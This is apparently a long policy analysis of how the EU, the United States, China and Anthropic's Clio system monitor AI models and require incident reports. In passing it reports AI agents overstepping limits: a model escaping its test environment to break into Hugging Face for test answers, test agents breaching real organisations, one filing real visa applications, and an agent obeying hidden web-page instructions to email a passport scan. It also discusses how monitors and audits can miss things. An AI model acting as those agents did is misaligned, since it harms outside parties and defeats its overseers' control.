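The Commission has also threatened stronger action. After incidents involving OpenAI's agents, spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

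### Checking compliance continuously

Companies could give authorities more up-to-date information without sending them logs. In January 2026, the European standards body ETSI published a method for this, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008), which is meant to replace occasional audits with automated checks of a system in use. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* explains that audit documents often describe an AI system as it was months ago, before its data, settings and model changed.

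A company first lists the laws and standards that apply to its system. It then works out which qualities and risks matter, turns them into requirements it can measure, and sets up software to take the measurements. The software collects evidence as the system runs and updates a record of whether the system still conforms. In ETSI's two worked examples, the company checks a customer-support ticket assistant for leaks of personal data and a demand-forecasting program for changes in the incoming data.

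The Dublin company might require the hiring tool to shortlist women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. If 100 women and 100 men apply each day and a fair tool shortlists 20% of each group on average, the tool would fail this test by chance on about one day in five, because the daily numbers are small. With weekly totals, a fair tool would fail in only about one week in 50, while a faulty tool that shortlisted 12% of women would fail in about 99 weeks out of 100.

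The company would therefore probably have caught such a fault by the second week of March, seven weeks before the recruiter did. Checking every minute would not have helped. The choice of metric matters more than the frequency of checks, because a test that compared only women and men could miss a fault that harmed older applicants. Companies also have no agreed set of metrics, the same gap that participants in NIST's workshops described.

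ETSI's specification has three versions, and each gives a different group access to the results. In a self-assessment, the company checks itself. In a third-party assessment, an outside auditor examines the evidence. In certification, another body uses the findings to attest that the system conforms. The specification also provides for different documentation for different audiences, so a customer could learn that the tool had passed without seeing applicants' scores. The three main roles are the company under audit, the auditor and the attesting body, and none of them belongs to a regulator.

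A regulator could still ask for the results, or a future law could require companies to send them automatically. Under such a law, the Dublin company would report one ratio a week, and the authority would request logs only when the ratio looked wrong. The Act does not require this reporting, and companies do not have to use ETSI's method. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act* calls the method the first specification for tracking regulatory requirements continuously and automatically, but the institute helped write that specification.

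For some checks, EU law largely limits companies to sending results instead of records. The Omnibus allows a company to process data on ethnicity or health to detect bias if no other method is effective, but the company may not give other parties access to that data. A central body could receive the finding that a tool disadvantaged an ethnic group, but probably not the records behind it.

### Is access on request fast enough?

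The main advantage of the EU's approach is that authorities receive much less data. To investigate the March update, the French authority needs a few months of logs from one tool. With a live feed, it would hold records on everyone who applied for a job through any such tool, nearly all of whom had no complaint.

Responsibility also stays with the company that can fix the fault. If a regulator had received the same scores and raised no alarm, the Dublin company could argue that nobody could have been expected to notice the fault. The company can't use this excuse under the Act, because it has the duty to monitor the system.

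The drawback is delay. In the example, nobody noticed the fault for 61 days. The Dublin company could then take up to 15 days to report it, and the authority another seven to act, for a total of 83 days. A live feed could remove some of the last 22 days, but it could shorten the first 61 only if the regulator's software detected what both companies had missed. A weekly check by the Dublin company would save more time without sending any applicant's data outside the company.

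This defence assumes that the company wants to find the fault. The deadline for reporting an incident starts when somebody becomes aware of it, so a company that hardly looks for incidents may never have to report one. The authority might then have no reason to ask for its logs. Even careful companies could miss a bias that several hiring tools share.

The AI Office has opened other channels for reporting problems. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous tool for whistleblowers, a complaints tool for the public, and a route for companies that build products on someone else's model. These channels depend on people noticing a problem. For example, an applicant rejected by an AI tool has little way of knowing that it also rejected thousands of similar people.

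Delay matters more for agents, because they can break into systems long before a two-day or five-day deadline expires. Help Net Security reports that an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for test answers. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached real organisations during security tests, because a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. However, both cases happened during developers' tests, so a feed limited to products on the market would have missed them too.

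### Whether the authorities could handle more

A live feed would also need people to read it, and the EU has struggled to set up the authorities for the system it already has. It gave delays in setting up national authorities, along with missing technical standards, as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The European Commission also missed the Act's deadline of 2 August 2025 for guidance on incident reports. Its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) appeared on 26 September, and only as a draft for consultation.

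The Omnibus promises the AI Office "adequate resources" and calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but it sets no number and leaves funding to the normal budget process. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office and the national authorities. The office can also appoint outside auditors and recover its costs from companies that break the rules. It has sought contractors to help evaluate the safety and security of agents.

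This evidence is indirect. It shows delays and a reliance on outside specialists, but not how many staff could analyse an AI company's logs or how long they would take. The speed of the August requests suggests that the AI Office can question companies quickly. Reading live records would be a much larger job, and the office has not yet shown publicly that it can investigate a single model from its logs.

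## The United States: companies monitor and outside auditors check

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act. Its main national arrangement for monitoring advanced AI is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for all AI), a voluntary agreement about a page long. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Under the accord, companies keep their own telemetry, pay an outsider to check how well they monitor their models, and report the results to their own directors.

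### Four layers and twenty visa applications

The accord sets out four layers of controls and audits, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes. In the first, a company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developer intends) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company must also ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". In the second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that problems get fixed. In the third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. In the fourth, an independent board committee receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company acts on them.

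An incident at Anthropic illustrates what each layer might do. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model under test that was meant to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them.

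Under the first layer, Anthropic's software should have detected a test agent contacting a live government website, and ideally blocked the request. The internal team would have found out why it didn't. The auditor could later have tested whether the repaired control stopped similar requests, and the board committee would have read the findings. But none of the four layers would have required anyone to tell the State Department. The department, which had the forms on its own system, learnt from Anthropic that a model had sent them.

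The accord also covers training, which a feed limited to products on the market would not, but it leaves out many of the companies that hold records. Amazon and Microsoft, which host AI models for many businesses, have not signed it, and neither have the companies that deploy agents in banks and shops. None of the layers specifies which logs a company must keep or for how long.

### The first deadlines

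The accord had no timetable until 3 December 2026, when the six companies met members of the administration's AI task force. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates from the White House's statement.

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
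| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance |

The controls are supposed to monitor models' alignment in "critical areas" that the government and the companies have yet to define fully, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news report.

Each company must hire its auditor a month before it must have standards for the auditor to apply. If the auditor helps write those standards, it will later be checking its own work.

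### Nothing to enforce

According to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, the document imposes no penalties, and no federal agency supervises compliance. It also doesn't specify who counts as an independent auditor, how the auditor should test the controls, or what the auditor must report. Companies don't have to publish the results, so the public may have to take a company's word that it passed.

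In *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (Homeland Security News Wire), a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States judges the AI safety accord by the committee's test for its own agreements with companies. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The accord mostly states what the signatories "believe" each company "should" do, and the former official points out that nobody can ever show such a promise to be broken. The accord uses the word "will" only in a promise to hold regular meetings about standards.

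This reading is slightly too harsh, since the accord ends by stating that the companies are committed to the controls and audits. The December deadlines are also easier to check than anything in the original text, because a journalist can ask each company in January for the name of its auditor. However, Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* cites Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance specialist, who notes that the accord calls for "robust" controls but neither defines that term nor offers a way to measure it.

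### Incident reports to Washington

Under the accord, companies send no data to the government, but officials began demanding some within two weeks. Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications on 8 October. The next day, the Super Intelligence Force, Trump's new AI task force, announced that companies had to disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models. According to an Axios report cited in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), the task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. The task force's statement specified no means of enforcement and no penalty for companies that don't report incidents.

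The task force's leaders also warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Anthropic had reported at least five weeks after the last visa application and more than four months after the first. How much of that time was delay depends on when the company noticed.

Emil Michael, a senior Defense Department official, is designing a reporting system. In its account of the task force's first meeting on 15 October, the White House promised "early warnings and systemized notifications" of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues, as quoted in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules.) The meeting started the task force's 120-day work period, which ends on 12 February 2027. The members did not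 discuss new laws. On 12 November they heard about progress on national standards for reporting, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

A company would write these notices about particular events after someone there decided an event was worth reporting. They are not telemetry, though the company would need good telemetry to write them.

Three federal agencies have proposed a definition of what counts as an event. On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. A near-miss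 stops short of this but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The visa applications would almost certainly qualify as a control incident, because the test's designers had limited the agent to a practice form.

Ana's travel agent emailed a passport scan to a stranger because it followed instructions hidden in a web page. The agencies treat an action that an attacker prompted as instructed, so this one would not count as uninstructed, though it might still be an ordinary cybersecurity incident. To know which kind of report to write, the deployer would have to find out where the instruction came from, which would require the full trace, including the text of the page.

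Companies may not have such evidence. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* summarises a NIST workshop in May where more than 400 participants discussed how ordinary network monitoring can miss hidden instructions and changes in a model's behaviour. Investigators also struggle to reproduce incidents. Participants recommended recording more of an agent's reasoning, preserving evidence better, and using a common format for incident reports.

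### California's law and the federal proposals

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, already imposes a reporting duty with penalties. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it exactly a year before the accord, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and some of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

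Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law covers four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
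- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

This law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single event. The visa applications injured nobody and cost very little, so the developer probably would not have had to report them. Most break-ins during testing would fall outside the definition for the same reason, unless the model had also deceived its developer.

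In a short report, the developer gives the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer does not have to attach logs. Large developers also send the same office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

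SB 53's 15-day limit is the same as the EU's for most serious incidents, but the EU also counts discrimination and other breaches of fundamental rights as incidents.

The table compares these arrangements with the accord and with an earlier bill for a national database.

| Arrangement | What companies report | How fast | To whom | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Findings about their own controls | No limit | Their own board committee | Voluntary; first deadline on 31 December |
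| Task force's demand | Security incidents involving their models | Immediately | Federal officials | No stated penalty; reporting system in preparation |
| SB 53, incidents | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | State emergency office, or an appropriate authority in urgent cases | In force since January 2026 |
| SB 53, internal use | Summaries of risk assessments | Normally every three months | State emergency office | In force since January 2026 |
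| Secure AI Act of 2024 | Security and safety incidents | Voluntary, so no limit | A public database | Lapsed in January 2025 |

Voluntary guidance therefore defines an incident most broadly, while the law that carries fines defines it narrowly. Gailmard and colleagues recommend this pattern, but other companies could learn from near-misses before anyone dies, and a company has little to gain by volunteering its own.

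SB 53 also lets the state office accept federal incident-reporting rules that are at least roughly as strict as California's, and a developer could then comply by following those. The task force's system would have to cover everything on California's list to qualify.

In Congress, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would put reporting duties into national law, but it was still a bill when the companies signed the accord. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed that developers make quarterly disclosures and report serious events within four days. US securities law similarly requires listed companies to file quarterly reports and disclose major events within four business days. Quarterly figures would suit slow changes, such as a rise in the number of agents a company runs unsupervised, and the notices would cover emergencies. In October the group added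 a framework that would require firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. A regulator could learn little about this use of AI from products on the market.

The main argument for a national incident database is that reports sent to separate offices are hard to compare. Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis proposed a public database in the Secure AI Act of 2024, but the bill lapsed when that Congress ended. Hoefer argues that AI harms will be easier to address if everyone works from a shared factual record. A database could show, for example, that agents from four developers escaped through the same kind of misconfigured test network, which each developer might have taken for its own mistake. But unless reporting was compulsory, the database would contain only what companies or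 outside researchers chose to enter.

### Why telemetry might belong inside the company

Speed is the best argument for leaving the records where they are. One of the ten federal practices is a "monitored gateway", which carries all of an agent's network traffic and allows connections only to approved addresses. If Anthropic's test agent had been behind one, the gateway could have refused the connection to the State Department in a fraction of a second. The form would have been sent before a regulator who saw the attempt in a live feed could recognise that the agent was under test, find the right person at Anthropic and ask them to stop it.

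Expertise is another reason to leave monitoring to the companies. Their engineers know what a normal test run looks like, and the government has few people who do. The federal centre that tests AI models, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the news agency that the centre's staff had been asked by the White House to report to it informally. Some critics fear that this will make the centre's findings political, which would be a further reason not to give it sensitive records. A government that wanted a capable regulator could pay for one, so this argument depends on present conditions.

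The third consideration is confidentiality. An auditor can sign the confidentiality terms that a hospital or bank has agreed with its AI supplier and read the records on the supplier's premises. A standing feed to the government could break those terms and might run into constitutional limits on searches. Legal protection for the sharing that companies already do is also uncertain. A 2015 law protects firms that monitor for cyber threats and share what they find, but as of mid-November, it was due to expire in December.

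### An auditor sees what the company shows

The argument against this approach is that the company under scrutiny decides what evidence is available. CNA reports that AI companies have often disclosed their agents' break-ins weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Some of the organisations that the agents broke into never noticed, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*, so the developer's records may be the only evidence of a break-in. In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported gaps in one company's internal monitoring, and the company then widened its coverage.

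This difficulty remains even when both sides act in good faith. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If a company decides that short test runs need no monitoring, an auditor could truthfully report that every control worked even though an agent was sending forms to a government website during one of those runs. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the accord leaves companies free to set the scope of their own oversight.

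Checking more records would not help. Say the auditor picks 3,000 recorded agent runs at random and finds no incident in any of them. By the sampling formula that Cankaya uses for treaties, the auditor can be 95% confident that incidents occurred in no more than 0.1% of recorded runs. If *b* is this limit and *u* is the share of runs that the company never recorded, then

highest possible share of all runs with an incident = (1 − *u*)*b* + *u*

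If the company recorded all its runs, the answer is 0.1%. If it left out a tenth of them, the answer is about 10.1%, because the sample contains no information about those runs. Ten times as many checks would then lower *b* to 0.01%, but the answer only to about 10.0%.

The auditor's more useful job would be to find runs missing from the monitoring. Financial auditors look for hidden accounts partly by asking a company's bank for its balances instead of relying on the company's books. An AI auditor could similarly compare the monitored runs with bills for computing power. If the company was billed for a million chip-hours in a month and the monitored runs added up to 900,000, it would have to explain the rest. The accord does not entitle an auditor to see such bills, and each company will negotiate its own terms.

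It will also pay the auditor. National Law Review points out that an evaluator the company chooses can still do a meaningful review, but its credibility depends on safeguards for its independence, and the accord contains none. Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from rules that kept out less qualified competitors, but the question is fair. If six companies are looking for an auditor in the same month, the most lenient candidates may find work most easily.

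California's SB 813 would deal with this by having the state approve the auditors. Under the version Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, the attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models, and could have withdrawn the designation from any that did the job badly. Developers with a certificate would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm their models caused, which is a stronger incentive than anything in the accord. The defence would also have made bad audits more harmful, since a careless auditor would have helped protect a developer from lawsuits by people its model had harmed.

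Outsiders could also be placed inside the company permanently, where they could watch the monitoring as it happened and ask about whatever it left out, while the records stayed on the premises. In mid-September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for regulation that would require outside audits and permanent embedded evaluators at every US company building frontier models. Nautilus reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and committed to embedded evaluators. About two weeks later both companies signed the accord, which requires an auditor but not embedded evaluators.

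## China: duties on AI services and a live feed from electric cars

Chinese companies that offer AI to the public are under closer state supervision than American or European ones. In practice they need a regulator's approval to launch, and they must report users who break the law. But they keep their own logs, as companies do in the EU. China does run a live central feed for electric cars, which was already collecting data from more than a million of them in 2018.

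### Registration before launch

The main rules are in the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, and exempt AI that a company or university uses only internally. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

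The measures give little detail about how registration works. The pseudonymous writer Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, pieced the process together from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024. A company submits documents, including its list of blocked keywords and its test questions, and gives the provincial regulator accounts to test the model. If officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again. No company formally fails, but the process can take a long time. Scholars disagree about whether this is registration or licensing. "Licensing" seems closer, since the CAC can keep a service offline until it is satisfied.

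By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Local offices had registered another 955 applications that run on someone else's registered model. In mid-2025, the number of registered services was 439, according to MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025). These figures are not counts of models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes.

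Each application must display a registration number and the name of the model it uses. This would make it easier to carry out Stein and colleagues' plan for linking usage data to harm, because a person who complains about an application can find out which model it uses.

The registers probably omit many AI products. In July 2026 the CAC announced that a campaign against AI abuses had dealt with more than 14,000 offending products, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (July 2026). Even in October the two registers had only 2,200 entries in total. Unless the campaign counted products very differently from the registers, most of the offending products were not registered.

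### What a provider has to watch for

If a user in Chengdu asked a registered chatbot to write a leaflet calling for Tibetan independence, the leaflet would fall under the Interim Measures' ban on content that incites separatism. The Measures also ban content that promotes terrorism, obscenity or ethnic hatred. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model and tell the authorities. If the provider finds that somebody is using the service for illegal activities, it must warn, suspend or otherwise act against the user, store the records and report the matter. Article 14 gives no deadline beyond "promptly" and no format for the report.

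A Chinese provider may have to report offences committed by a person, including political speech, whereas incident reports in California and the EU mainly cover what a model did.

A national standard describes how providers should look for such content. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), also known as GB/T 45654, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks a recommended standard, but this one is meant to support registration and testing, so a provider has good reason to follow it. Its monitoring requirements are fairly concrete:

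- The provider checks what users type, using keyword lists, classifiers and other means. It announces a rule for suspending users who repeatedly enter "illegal or unhealthy information".
- It continuously monitors the model's inputs for attacks, such as injected instructions and attempts to steal data.
- It employs monitoring staff in proportion to the size of the service.
- It regularly tests the model and has emergency measures ready.

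The standard's suggested keyword list has at least 10,000 entries, and the provider updates it at least once a week. The provider also keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subversion to breaches of privacy. At least 90% of the answers sampled from the model's raw output, before any filter, must contain none of these risks.

In a separate test, the model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The questions it ought to answer include some about China's political system, history and beliefs, so a company can't pass by refusing every question on a sensitive topic.

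In the Chengdu example, the keyword list would probably catch the request and the chatbot would refuse. The attempt would count towards the user's suspension. A history student asking about the same movement might trigger the same keywords. The standard limits wrongful refusals in testing, but not how often user screening may flag harmless messages.

China's rules also cover models that run on a phone, where no host sees the conversation. The provider must build in a security module that checks the output against a keyword list and keeps safety logs. The phone must be able to upload the logs when it is online, or let somebody export them. Three such services completed registration in September and October 2026.

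### Inspections instead of a feed

Since 2017, the Cybersecurity Law has required network operators, including online services, to keep network logs for at least six months, the same minimum the EU sets for high-risk AI. Article 19 of the Interim Measures also requires providers of AI services to cooperate with inspections. They must explain where their training data came from, how it was labelled and how their algorithms work, and give inspectors the technical help and data they need. Inspectors must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, the authorities can suspend the service.

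For input monitoring, the standard suggests that an assessor examine the provider's detection methods and its monitoring logs or records, and interview the monitoring staff to see whether they understand their job. These checks all happen after the event.

Neither the Interim Measures nor the national standard requires a continuous data connection from an AI service to the state. Under the standard, providers do the "continuous monitoring" of their own systems. An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026 and calls for stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks, but this is a general statement of state policy and creates no live feed. New rules for AI services that imitate human companions followed in July, and the government is working on a general AI law, which could go further.

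Officials may ask for things that the published rules don't mention. Lawyers told Bit Wise that procedures were poorly formalised and constantly changing, and that the CAC appeared to stay in touch with providers after launch, much as it does with social media companies. A regulator could use such contact to ask for regular data, even if no rule mentions it.

The CAC might have trouble reading a live feed. One lawyer said in 2024 that it was struggling to keep up with the number of registrations. It had registered 190 models by August of that year. More than six times as many services are now registered, and China had over 700 million users of generative AI at the end of June 2026.

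### From the car to the government

China's feed from electric cars also covers plug-in hybrids and fuel-cell vehicles. The standard GB/T 32960 governs the feed, and its first part sets out the data's route. Under the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Technical specifications for remote service and management system for electric vehicles* (2025), a terminal in the car sends data to the manufacturer's platform. The manufacturer forwards it to a public platform, which supplies information to the authorities responsible for vehicles and product quality. The manufacturer must also monitor for faults itself and regularly report to the public platform on how it is dealing with them.

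The third part of the standard, on the communication protocol and data format, requires a report at least every 30 seconds. Each report combines the data groups that apply to the vehicle, such as its general state, battery voltages and temperatures, motor, location and alarms. The current edition took effect on 1 November 2025.

The table shows a selection of the fields, which the consultation draft of the 2016 edition gives in full. The 2025 edition changed some details, including the range for speed.

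| Field | Range | Smallest step | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0 to 220 km/h | 0.1 km/h | 2 bytes |
| Mileage | 0 to 999,999.9 km | 0.1 km | 4 bytes |
| Battery charge | 0 to 100% | 1% | 1 byte |
| Voltage of each battery cell | 0 to 15 V | 0.001 V | 2 bytes |
| Temperature at each battery sensor | −40 to 210°C | 1°C | 1 byte |
| Longitude and latitude | Anywhere | A millionth of a degree | 4 bytes each |
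| Alarms, such as an overheating battery | On or off | – | 1 bit each |

In this draft, the 11 fields for the car's general state take up 18 bytes, about the size of a three-word text message. A millionth of a degree of latitude is 11 centimetres, finer than a car's satellite receiver can normally measure.

If a battery starts to overheat at 14:00 and sets off one of the two most serious levels of alarm, the system must supply readings taken at least once a second from 13:59:30 until the alarm ends. This lets investigators see the half-minute before the fault as well as what followed.

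Batteries can also catch fire in parked cars. For an hour after the driver switches the car off, the system checks the battery at least once a second, and it sends at least one report at the end of that hour. After that, the manufacturer sets the schedule for checks and reports anything abnormal.

The protocol also covers gaps in reporting, which are a serious problem for any overseer of AI. A car logs in before it starts reporting and logs out when it stops normally. If reports stop without a logout, the platform can detect that something went wrong but not whether the cause was a tunnel, a broken terminal or tampering. When the link between the platforms fails, the manufacturer stores the data and sends it later, going back up to seven days.

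### What officials and critics said about it

The most detailed public account of the system in use is *In China, your car could be talking to the government*, a 2018 Associated Press investigation that the South China Morning Post published. More than 200 manufacturers, including Tesla, Volkswagen and BMW, were then sending at least 61 data points per car to government-backed centres. A national centre at the Beijing Institute of Technology was receiving data from more than 1.1 million vehicles, and a city centre in Shanghai from more than 222,000.

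The number is presumably far higher now. China had 48.97 million of these vehicles in June 2026, according to Argus' *China's EV fleet nears 50mn in June on rapid adoption* (2026), but that figure covers the whole fleet, not just connected cars.

Officials said in 2018 that they used the data to improve public safety, plan infrastructure, develop the industry and catch companies that cheated on subsidies. The subsidy claim is easy to believe, because a car sold only on paper has no mileage. The safety claim is also plausible, but the officials' statement doesn't show that the data led to fewer fires.

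Critics thought the centres collected more data than these purposes needed. The Shanghai centre displayed the cars as moving dots on a wall-sized screen, and such a map could reveal where people live, work and worship. The centre had each car's identification number but had to ask the manufacturer for the owner's name, which it had done in the past. Police could match the number to the owner themselves, and could obtain the centre's data by formal request. Ding Xiaohua, the centre's deputy director, denied it was built for surveillance and said the government did not need such a platform to watch people.

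Manufacturers said that they obtained owners' consent, but the investigation found that owners generally did not know about the feed. One Tesla driver in Shanghai said he might not have bought the car if he had known. Manufacturers feared that the data would expose trade secrets, such as how a hybrid switches between petrol and battery power. Ding was open about wanting to earn money from the data.

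### Why cars are easier to monitor than chatbots

The manufacturers at first refused to share data with the Shanghai centre, but gave in when the government made sharing a condition for subsidies. Shanghai still ties benefits to data sharing. To qualify for the city's special licence plates in 2026, a car model needs national approval and its data must meet the city centre's connection requirements, under the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于2026年度上海市鼓励购买和使用新能源汽车实施办法相关操作流程的通知* (2025).

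China has similar leverage over public AI services because it can hold up their registration, but it lacks the other two conditions that made the car feed practical.

| Condition | Electric cars | AI services in China |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | Yes, with data connection as a condition for some benefits | Yes for public services; no for internal use or private copies of open-weight models |
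| One sender per product | A terminal in each car, tied to its identification number | One model may run on thousands of chips and serve many applications |
| Fixed numerical fields | Speeds, voltages, temperatures and positions in agreed units | Mostly text, images and actions, with no agreed measure of harm |

Having many senders is a nuisance, but good identifiers could reduce it. The lack of fixed fields is harder to overcome, though not because of the amount of data. If a tenth of China's electric fleet were driving or charging at once, and each message were 500 bytes, the cars would send about 160,000 messages, or 0.65 gigabits, a second. That is more than half the earlier estimate for the text of every ChatGPT conversation.

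A simple program can read the cars' messages, however. It compares each temperature with a limit, and 80°C means the same in a Tesla as in a BYD. (Share trades also fit into fixed fields, which made it easier for the United States to build a central record of them.) When the program raises a false alarm, a mechanic can inspect the battery and confirm that nothing was wrong, and engineers can use that result to improve the limit. A request to an AI service for help with a computer network contains no measurement to compare with a limit, and even the whole conversation may not show whether the request was part of an attack.

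Cars partly share this problem. The 2016 draft defined the most serious alarm as one where the driver should stop at once or call for help, but left each manufacturer to decide which faults qualified. A cautious manufacturer could therefore report more alarms than a careless one. The government can check a car's alarms against the underlying voltages and temperatures, but the equivalent check on an AI service means reading people's conversations.

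China could still define numerical fields for AI, most obviously by having each provider send an hourly count of the messages it flagged under each of the 31 risks in its national standard. But one of those risks is harm to the "national image", and two providers could easily give different counts for the same conversations. A feed of requests, errors and model versions would be more reliable, but it would not distinguish the request for a leaflet in Chengdu from any other request.

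## Anthropic's Clio: usage statistics drawn from private conversations

Checking an AI company's count of harmful messages means reading users' messages, and most of those users have done nothing wrong. Anthropic has tried having an AI model do the reading. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that sorts up to millions of conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, into topics and reports how common each topic is. When Anthropic's analysts use it for research, they see only the topics and the figures. No regulator takes part, but the system is a useful test of how much an overseer could learn without reading anyone's conversations.

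### From a conversation to a topic

One of the paper's examples comes from WildChat, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations that users agreed to share. In it, a user asks how to reduce the load on a graphics chip while running a particular command to train a language model.

1. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, reads the conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wants and in which language. Its instructions are to leave out names, places and other proper nouns, and to use at most two sentences. The summary of the example mentions the chip and the language model but no longer includes the command.
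2. Another program turns each summary into 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the summaries into *k* groups. It assigns each summary to the nearest of *k* centre points, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats this until the groups settle.
3. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. Without the second rule, one person with hundreds of similar chats could form a group alone. Anthropic has not published either minimum.
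4. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads 50 random summaries from each remaining group and 50 from just outside it, then writes a name and a two-sentence description. The example's group is called "Provide technical guidance on large language model development and implementation".
5. The larger model also scores each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that fail. A description that could identify one person scores 1, and one that narrows the field to a few thousand people scores 3, which is a pass.

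The privacy score measures only whether people can be identified. A description of a user's suicidal thoughts scores 5 if it contains no identifying details.

Clio finally arranges the groups under broader headings. The example falls under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields", which reveals almost nothing about it. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, so a million would cost less than $500.

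### Accuracy and privacy in the 2024 tests

These results come from models that are now two years old.

| What Anthropic tested | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether summaries matched the conversations | 200 conversations that people read, half of them flagged as possibly harmful | 96% accurate |
| Whether conversations belonged in their groups | 5,904 conversations in 183 groups | About 3% did not clearly belong |
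| Whether Clio could recover known topics | 19,476 invented conversations in 15 languages | 94% in the right one of 20 categories |
| The same for harmful topics | 19,488 invented conversations | 84% in the right one of 18 categories |
| Private information in raw conversations | 5,000 real conversations | In about 10% |
| Private information in the summaries | The same conversations | In about 1.5% |
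| Private information in the group descriptions | The same conversations | None found |

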